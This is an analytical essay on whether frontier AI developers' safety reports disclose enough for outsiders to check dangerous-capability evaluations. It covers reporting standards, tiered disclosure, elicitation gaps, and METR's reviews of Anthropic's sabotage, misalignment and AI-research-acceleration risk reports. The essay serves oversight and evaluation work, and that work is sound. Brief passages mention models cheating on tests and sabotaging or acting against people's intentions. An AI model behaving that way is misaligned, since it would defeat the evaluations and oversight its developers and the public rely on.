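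Anthropic's policy is meant to make up for this with updates between editions. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how the model affected the last risk report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope.

These rules soon proved hard to apply. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment, because some partners outside Anthropic had been using the model for several weeks by then. The post expresses much less confidence that the company broke the 30-day rule. The 30 days start when Anthropic "determines" that a model is in scope, but the policy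 set no deadline for determining this and didn't define "public deployment" or "significant".

Anthropic could reasonably answer that a limited research programme is not a public deployment. The more serious problem is that readers have to argue about it, and better triggers would remove most of the argument. A deadline could run from the day a company first gives a model to anyone outside the company, or from the day more than a stated number of staff can use it. The company could prove either date from its records.

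A company with frequent releases and powerful internal models needs both kinds of report. The periodic report should contain the full argument and its extension clause. Each system card can then be shorter, as long as it states whether the new model meets the clause's conditions and gives the evidence. If the model doesn't meet them, the company should update the full argument before the release instead of waiting for the next edition.

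## What must a report disclose before a reader can check it?

To decide whether a result still applies to a newer model, a reader needs to know how the developer obtained that result. Developers often publish a score without most of this information, so even a correct score can mislead.

### Six additions to one score

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that "the model scored 62 per cent on a biology test". The model could have patchy textbook knowledge, or it could troubleshoot experiments as well as a professional virologist. In the table below, the developer adds six items. The 60 per cent threshold and the experts' average come from sample texts in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The other details are invented.

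| Item | What the developer adds | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "We tested a near-final version of the model with its safeguards off." | Customers will get these answers from the product. |
| Number of questions | "It answered 31 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly. We drew them at random from a set of 200." | The test had hundreds of questions, or the developer picked the ones that suited it. |
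| Elicitation | "It had no tools and one attempt at each question. With a search tool and more time to reason, it scored 78 per cent." | The model can't do better than 62 per cent. |
| Human baseline | "Fifteen biologists with doctorates averaged 62 per cent on the same questions." | As in a school examination, 62 per cent is a mediocre mark. |
| Uncertainty | "The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's score is 48 to 74 per cent." | The model is exactly as good as the experts, and better than a rival that scored 58. |
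| Threshold | "We decided before testing that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill, and that a higher score would lead to further tests." | A score of 62 per cent proves that the model is dangerous, or is low enough to ignore. |

The additions come to about 110 words, and they need to be read together. The model seems to have just passed the threshold, but its confidence interval extends down to 48 per cent, so its true ability could be on either side. For the lower end of the interval to reach 60 per cent with a score of 62, the developer would need roughly

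$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{(0.62 - 0.60)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

questions. Few developers could write that many good ones. Elicitation settles the matter more cheaply. With a search tool and more time, the interval is 65 to 87 per cent, which is entirely above the threshold, so the developer has to run the further tests. Someone who saw only the 62 per cent would have no idea that this had happened.

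A report should also describe its human baseline in detail. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how long the experts had, what they could look up and how the developer motivated them, because a model looks more dangerous than it is when compared with experts who didn't try hard. Beginners' scores would help too, because if biology undergraduates had averaged 60 per cent, the test would hardly measure expertise.

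Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Without a human baseline, readers could see that the new model was better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues compared the same results with published expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

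Even with all six additions, a report doesn't show readers any of the test questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. One example question, with the pathogen's name blacked out, would have shown them which.

### What each standard is for

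STREAM is meant to let an outsider judge a chemical or biological benchmark from one document. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria).** Developers state what the test measures, who might misuse that ability and how, and which scores would rule it in or out. They also give an example question and answer.
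- **Test construction, grading and scoring (9).** These cover the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or another model graded the answers.
- **Model elicitation (3).** Developers identify the version they tested, the safeguards that were active, and the methods they used to get the best performance.
- **Model performance (3).** Besides the main scores, developers give the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions.
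- **Baseline performance (5).** Developers report how human experts did and under what conditions, or explain why they made no human comparison and what they used instead.
- **Results interpretation (5).** Developers state their conclusion, what would have changed it, how they expect performance to improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

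For each criterion, a grader gives 1 point if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it satisfies it partially and 0 if it doesn't. To get partial credit, a report must include everything on a list of minimum contents. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Information in another document doesn't count, even if the developer links to it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

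A developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test of an unsafe model, because the purpose is to let others judge the test for themselves. The current version also isn't sufficient for uplift studies, in which people attempt laboratory or planning tasks with and without AI help, and which can reflect the real danger more closely than a set of questions.

*Audit Cards* deals with the people who did the testing and the conditions they worked under. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) based it on a review of 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. It has six features:

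- Auditor identity covers the evaluators' expertise and track record.
- Scope covers what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the results obsolete.
- Methodology covers how they ran the tests and interpreted the scores.
- Resource access covers their time, money and computing power, and how much of the system they could reach.
- Process integrity covers who chose them and who paid them.
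- Review mechanisms cover whether anyone independent checked the work and how readers can get errors corrected.

Evaluators should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. Suppose two teams run the same biology test and describe their grading equally well, but the developer chose and paid one team and gave it three days, while the other had a public grant and three months. If the teams disagreed about how well they had elicited the model's capabilities, a reader would probably trust the second team more.

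Evaluation Cards are for readers who want to compare results scattered across leaderboards, company blogs and research papers. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the researchers derived a list of what evaluators should document from 52 papers, chosen from 748 candidates, and from interviews with practitioners (10 according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). They then built software that fills in as much as it can from existing sources, because evaluators have rarely kept up with new forms. It adds four signals to the results:

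- Reproducibility flags missing settings that someone would need to run the test again.
- Reporting completeness measures how much of the expected documentation exists for a benchmark.
- Provenance shows whether the score came from the model's developer or from someone else.
- Comparability warns that scores differ noticeably between set-ups or between the organisations reporting them.

The software also traces a score to the exact part of a test that produced it. For instance, one source's score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is the model's accuracy on a single part of a 500-question version of that benchmark. Researchers see the missing settings by name, while policymakers read in plain language that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

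Governments have proposed shorter lists. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice on the minimum to disclose: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the caveats and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Almost any evaluator could provide these five items, and STREAM largely leaves out the last. But the list doesn't include a threshold or a human baseline, so a report could follow it and still leave readers unable to tell whether a score of 62 per cent is high.

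All four mainly cover tests that someone has already decided to report. METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, covers disclosure more broadly, setting out areas for transparency and technical questions a developer could answer. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, lists training processes and the capabilities of internal models, including unreleased ones, but it is weak evidence for the details.

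### What developers and evaluators leave out

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, then settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, presumably because some are alternatives. For example, a developer that used human graders for a test doesn't have to describe an automatic grader.

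For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three developers fully met the criterion in some test. For another 8, at least one developer partly met it, and no developer met the remaining 7. No single test came close to this combined result. The most complete account of a test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most notable omissions from all three reports were example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Other omissions differed between companies, so each could have improved its report by including what another had disclosed. All three had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and it left out the expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

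Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so their results probably make the industry's reporting in that period look better than it was. They also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and their sample is now well over a year old. All three had helped write STREAM, so they are expert at grading reports against its criteria but not neutral about whether those criteria are the right ones.

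The *Audit Cards* survey was broader and less detailed. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports written by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025. The scale ran from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average across all features and principles was 0.86.

| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Scope | 1.25 |
| Methodology | 1.15 |
| Review mechanisms | 1.10 |
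| Auditor identity | 0.75 |
| Resource access | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | 0.15 |

Only seven reports included any information about access and resources, and only three about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The second omission matters less in a system card, since readers already know that the developer's staff work for the developer. But all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes also scored 0 for process integrity. Outside evaluators are useful largely because they are independent, and these reports gave readers no way to judge that independence.

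Evaluators have since begun to write their own standards. SecureBio follows a set of principles in every assessment to keep its work independent and transparent. These principles expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Reuel and colleagues made the largest count of missing information, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A less strict rule would barely lower that figure, because the limit on the length of the model's answers was missing for 95.6 per cent, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, for 93.9 per cent. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the expected documentation.

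The software collects results mainly from leaderboards, testing programs and contributors, so it would probably miss a setting that a developer had described deep in a long PDF. Its figures therefore don't show that 96.5 per cent of system cards are inadequate. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative, although the same problem could affect it. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent.

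Readers can seldom make up for missing details with a second measurement, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of the pairs. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. A difference that size could come from the harness, the prompt or a mistake, and readers cannot tell which without the settings.

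The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers as whole companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks and the effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

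Some of that fall happened because the index made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores, at 14 points each, but the average without them would still be only about 45. IBM's score of 95 shows that secrecy isn't inevitable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

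The index is consistent with the impression that safety reports have become more detailed, because a company can add pages about its biology tests while disclosing less about its training data.

### What disclosure costs

Some of the missing details would be dangerous to publish. A developer that published the prompts it used to get past a model's safeguards would be showing others how to do the same. A complete threat model might show an attacker which step to work on. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave out sensitive details without losing marks if an independent body receives those details and makes a statement about them in the report.

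But few of the details missing from reports would be dangerous to publish. Confidence intervals, the number of questions and the name of the organisation that paid for the evaluation would not help anyone build a weapon. When a developer cites security as a reason for saying little, readers can reasonably ask why these are missing too.

Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. The Canadian institute warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to keep a large proportion of a test private to reduce the risk substantially. Private questions also help evaluators detect the problem, because a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. Publishing one example does little harm, and readers learn far more about the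 test from it than from the test's title.

Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold elicitation details. If a team has spent two months finding prompts and tools that raise a model's score, competitors may want to use them in their own products. But claims that a model lacks a capability depend heavily on elicitation, so the developer should at least report how many people worked on it, for how long, and how much the score rose.

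A duty to publish might also discourage companies from looking for risks, according to PulseAugur's summary of METR's note. A company that tests for sabotage and finds some would have to disclose it, but it could avoid this by not testing. Standards can reduce this temptation by making developers list the important risks they haven't tested for, so that missing tests count against them instead of going unnoticed.

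A report's length has surprisingly little to do with how much a reader can check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) puts the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 122 pages, of which 36 are about the most serious risks. Reed and colleagues still found no chemical or biological test in the card that met more than 11 of 23 criteria. Adding the six items from the 62 per cent example to 12 tests would take a developer about 1,300 words, or three pages, and less if it described the model version and the usual elicitation only once. The human baseline would take the most work if nobody had yet measured one, but that work would be in doing the research.

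The most serious drawback of a checklist may be that developers learn to satisfy it without telling readers anything useful. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions. For example, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote a test's questions, because a developer could answer a vaguer question with "we developed the test carefully." They also had five people apply a draft of the checklist to two reports, and clarified it in response to their feedback.

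A developer can answer a specific question without giving the reader useful information. It has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, but it could choose a result that no current model could produce. In the 62 per cent example, it might say that a score of 99 would have worried it. Graders who only check whether the developer stated a condition would give it credit. A grader who knows biology would notice the problem, but would then be judging the quality of the argument, a task that STREAM is meant to leave to readers.

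Developers can also lie. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. A reporting standard can make a false claim easier to investigate, but an outsider can't expose the claim without access to the evidence.

The standards differ in how much pressure they put on developers. Under STREAM, a report that fully satisfies 27 criteria but misses one still counts as insufficient. That gives developers a reason to meet every criterion, but also a reason to give token answers. Evaluation Cards have no pass mark and only make omissions visible. The aim is to encourage wider use, though a company that doesn't mind looking secretive can ignore them. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming. A sensible compromise would be to require basic facts, such as the model version, the number of questions and the uncertainty,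 and to ask experts to judge harder matters such as elicitation.

### Giving different details to different readers

Tiered disclosure can reduce some of these drawbacks. Evaluators publish what is safe and share more sensitive details with people who can use them responsibly. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes three tiers.

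| Who receives it | Examples of what they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations and a harmless example question |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results |
| The developer and others responsible for fixing the problem | Ways to exploit a particular model, private test questions and details of training data |

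In the 62 per cent example, the public would get the six additions and a question with the pathogen's name removed. A government institute would also get the prompts and the full threat model. If testers had found a way past the safeguards, they would tell only the developer and anyone else who needed to act on it, at least until the developer had fixed the problem or a set time had passed.

Elicitation is the hardest item to assign to a disclosure tier. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish it in detail, with example prompts if possible. The Forum puts these details in the middle tier, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted them public. It suggests publishing general principles or the number of hours spent instead. The Forum's members would have to make the disclosures, so they have an interest in keeping the public tier small. But the two approaches are compatible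 if an independent body receives the details and publishes a statement about them.

A report that cites an outside review has to say what the reviewer did and concluded. "A government institute reviewed our evaluation" could mean that one official read a summary. Readers can compare later results with a statement like "The institute read every prompt, ran ten of the questions itself and thinks further effort would raise the score by less than 5 points." The report should also mention anything the institute asked for and didn't receive.

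Private disclosure can help, as it did in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities weren't misleading. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of those answers, so they need to know what METR asked.

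Tiered disclosure can mislead readers when the results determine who sees the details. If a developer publishes its method when a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, but moves the method to a private tier when the model passes, readers will learn most about the reassuring tests. They might also assume that a test they never heard about went well. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that evaluators may need to withhold more after a worrying result. It also reports some experts' view that evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check that claim.

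Developers can keep this flexibility without leaving readers to guess. Before testing, they could publish a list of the tests they plan to run and the tier they expect to use for each kind of detail. Afterwards, they could account for every test on the list, even if for some tests they can safely publish only the overall level of risk and the name of the body that has seen the rest.

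## Do published reports support their own conclusions?

A developer can disclose every detail of a test without explaining why the result means that a model is safe. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that this explanation was usually missing. His post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used test results to argue that their models weren't too dangerous.

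A report can reach a true conclusion without giving good evidence for it. Stein-Perlman also discusses Meta's early tests of hacking ability, in which the company's model got low scores. Meta took these scores as evidence that the model was far from dangerous. Other researchers then repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one set of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests had given the company no good reason to think so.

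### Strong scores without an explanation

OpenAI's biology tests of o3 are his main example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would put them over its High threshold. On the first of the four tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning that scores were close to the maximum and the test could measure little further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

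Someone who saw only these results would probably guess that o3 was over the threshold. OpenAI concluded that it wasn't, but didn't explain how it decided, how a test score translates into help for a novice, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI may have had a good explanation. For instance, it had used the easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which is a reason to find the scores less alarming, but OpenAI needed to explain this to readers.

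Google DeepMind's reason for its conclusion was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people past the main bottlenecks in making a weapon, but it published little evidence for this. The claim presumably came from open-ended testing, which Google mentioned, but it published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

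Anthropic accepted that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and gave it stronger safeguards, but said that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. It repeatedly and correctly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

The reports on hacking had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level Capture the Flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system solved 70 per cent of them, and OpenAI never said what score would have been sufficient. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed two of three tests on simulated networks, and Anthropic said Opus 4 generally did better, so Opus 4 must have done well. Yet Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous abilities. Google didn't publish its thresholds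 either, but its hacking scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the missing effort

A low score supports the claim that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to raise the score. Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of its evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks developed by METR. A score of 1 on RE-Bench corresponds very roughly to expert performance.

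| Model | Who ran the test | Score on the same part of RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | METR | 0.51 |

In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, which was 0.03 higher than the older model. But the older model scored 0.30 higher in METR's tests than in Anthropic's, which is ten times the difference between the two models. If METR's methods had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the same amount, it would have scored 0.54. Anthropic's conclusion might still have held, because 0.54 is well below an expert's score, but readers could not have worked that out from the 0.24 alone.

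The number of attempts also affected scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at each AI research task. Google DeepMind originally did the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

### Replies and later system cards

Anthropic partly addressed the RE-Bench comparison in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce. Some of the gap may also come from how METR reported its results. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic should have said how much of the gap each cause explained, because if most of it came from poor elicitation, Anthropic's scores meant very little.

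He also acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about giving models only one attempt on a well-known coding benchmark. Allowing one attempt is sensible for measuring how useful a product is, but harder to defend for showing that a model can't do something. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts for that purpose, reasoning that developers could probably get a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time to succeed much more often.

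Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that the problem occurred but not how common it was. His complaint about missing explanations has better support, because Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three companies had stated which biology results would have changed its conclusion.

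Some later system cards explain more. The one for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, explains how Anthropic interpreted the model's mixed biology results. But Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision, which is almost exactly what Stein-Perlman had asked 17 months earlier.

Developers have also stopped making some of the claims that were hardest to support. When OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it no longer had to explain why a very high score on a hacking test was reassuring, but it did have to show that its safeguards were good enough, which requires different evidence.

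### How much evidence is enough?

A report supports its conclusion if its evidence should persuade a reasonable reader who began with doubts. Bayes' rule gives a rough way to check this:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

Here *D* means that the model is dangerous, *S* means that it is safe, and *E* is the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and a developer claims the chance is below 1 per cent. To persuade this reader, the developer needs evidence that is more than 11 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous.

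Suppose the developer's evidence is a survey in which staff say they doubt the model could do anything dangerous. They would say this 95 per cent of the time if the model were safe, but also 50 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, because few of them have tried to find out. The survey result is only 1.9 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so the reader's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. The model is probably safe, but the developer hasn't shown that this chance is below 1 per cent.

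A high score on a biology test is at least as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so o3's high scores were no reason to worry less. OpenAI must have based its reassurance on something else, and readers needed to know what it was.

### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

Stein-Perlman had to work from what companies published. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to unpublished material, so it could often consider whether a report's conclusion was true as well as whether the argument for it was good.

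METR's first review, in October 2025, covered the pilot report on sabotage, which Anthropic had written as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting against people's intentions in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR (2025) read an unredacted version of the report. Anthropic also shared sample data from the alignment tests for the Claude 4 system card, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its next autonomy threshold. METR could therefore check some of Anthropic's summaries against the underlying evidence. It also saw a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so it knew which objections the company's staff had already raised. METR agreed with Anthropic about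 the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

METR (2026) had more evidence of its own when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It had measured the model's time horizon and had preliminary results from several of its unreleased tests. METR hadn't collected the time horizons for the review, but it used them to judge what recent Anthropic models could do and how inclined they were to cheat. Anthropic also gave METR five passages missing from the public report. Part of Anthropic's case concerned what Opus 4.6 could do with the company's security and monitoring in place, so a high time horizon alone would not have refuted it.

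Anthropic revised this report during the review. METR assessed both versions and said it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revised one. It also promised another review if the final text contained changes that materially affected its opinion. Because METR published its view of both versions, readers can tell how good Anthropic's argument was before an outsider examined it.

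### May 2026: a true conclusion and an inadequate report

METR's next review separates the two questions more clearly than any of the others. It covers the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It said it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

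Most of its objections concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a company picks *n* employees at random and asks whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and everyone says no. The largest share of all staff who might say yes, at 95 per cent confidence, is

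$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 20 people surveyed agree, up to about 14 per cent of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. With 200 people, that limit falls to 1.5 per cent.

A small sample also makes mistakes more serious. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. If one answer in the invented survey of 20 was really missing, and that person would have said yes, the upper limit rises from 14 per cent to about 22. In a survey of 200, the same mistake could raise it only from 1.5 per cent to about 2.4. A single yes could also matter more than these percentages suggest, because it might come from the one employee who had given the model a month's work and seen it succeed.

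The miscount may have been an honest mistake, and METR didn't base its verdict on the miscount alone. But the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion and occurred in a summary that readers had to take on trust.

METR also criticised Anthropic's framing of the survey and the lack of detail in the questions. If employees can choose only between broad answers, a model that does a tenth of a researcher's job and one that does nine tenths may produce the same result. Surveying more people and asking better questions wouldn't completely solve the problem, because METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR took the same view of Anthropic's staff polls in November.

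Its objection to the overall argument was more fundamental. Anthropic had not considered that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it automated all of it. In a simple model, suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 80 per cent, it goes five times as fast, even though nobody could yet replace a researcher with the model. Real research has other delays, so these figures are probably too high. But a survey could correctly find that a model can't replace anyone while the company's research is already accelerating a great deal.

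METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence when a model is public, since customers would have had good reason to talk about such a success. But Anthropic couldn't have used this evidence to decide whether to release Opus 4.6, because the evidence didn't exist yet. It would also be useless for assessing a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

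A report's conclusion needs to be supported as well as true, because the developer has to make its decision with the evidence it has at the time. A developer that reaches a correct conclusion from inadequate evidence was lucky, and it may not be lucky with the next model.

METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options, and suggested that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the public text, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR recommends the original review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it.

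### October 2026: a review of the argument alone

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic announced much greater access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

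Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its premises are clear, whether each step follows, and whether it omits another explanation. They are much less able to judge whether the conclusion is true, because they can't discover an incident that the developer left out or check a summary against the records. For example, a reviewer might find a mistake like the miscounted answer in the February survey only by seeing the original responses.

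According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), apparently about this review, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that risk is low. If so, METR again accepted a conclusion while doubting how Anthropic had reached it. But METR had only the report to work from, so its agreement is weaker evidence of low risk than its agreement in May, when it had results from its own tests.

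Mowshowitz complained that in the August report Anthropic several times conceded a version of one of his objections and then left its conclusion unchanged. This isn't a fair description of the overall misalignment rating, which Anthropic raised, but it does identify a common weakness in reports that use words for levels of risk. If "low" covers 0.5 to 5 per cent, an objection could triple an estimate from 1 to 3 per cent without changing the rating, and readers couldn't tell whether the authors had taken the objection into account or ignored it. Authors who accept an objection should say roughly how much it changed their estimate, even if the rating stays the same.

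### November 2026: low risk and an early warning

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps the rating for automated research at low but describes the company as noticeably less confident in it than before. The company's best tests of individual tasks had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model lacked the relevant abilities.

The August report also covered Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when AI doubles its pace of progress. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

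Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. According to the blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), the risk report showed that capability growth was speeding up, but had not yet reached the doubled rate in Anthropic's definition.

METR checked this part of the report during its larger investigation of acceleration, for which it had far better access than for the misalignment review. On 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July had posed a low risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, apparently the one for "dramatic acceleration".

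Both judgements can be right because the threshold concerns how fast a company's models are improving, while the risk rating concerns how likely those models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Research could go twice as fast for several months without any model being able to cause a disaster. According to Cotra, expected progress also counts, so a company can cross the threshold before its research has sped up that much.

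Google DeepMind similarly reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early warning threshold for hacking. This meant that a revised model might reach the dangerous level within a few months, but Google did not think Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that level itself.

Some invented probabilities make the relationship clearer. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the July models had crossed the threshold. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if they had and 0.2 per cent if they hadn't. The overall chance is

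$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.2\% = 0.6\%$$

Finding out whether the model has crossed the threshold would change this figure to either 1 or 0.2 per cent. A developer might reasonably describe all three figures as low, but the answer would greatly affect what it should be doing, because its extra security and monitoring are supposed to be ready by the time the model crosses the threshold.

### Who had the better case on the threshold?

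In July, Anthropic had reasonable grounds to think it was still below the threshold. Two models that METR later used to measure acceleration probably weren't ready yet, and a change in a trend is hard to see with only a few new data points. AI also has to be a plausible cause of any acceleration, and METR thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025.

METR found that the public section understated the acceleration already under way, so the problem wasn't only hindsight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes with surprise that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That makes the finding somewhat more credible, since the team wasn't just confirming what it already believed.

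Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, in reply to the wider investigation, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. His uncertainty is reasonable because the speedup is difficult to measure, but it also weakens any confident claim that the increase is less than double.

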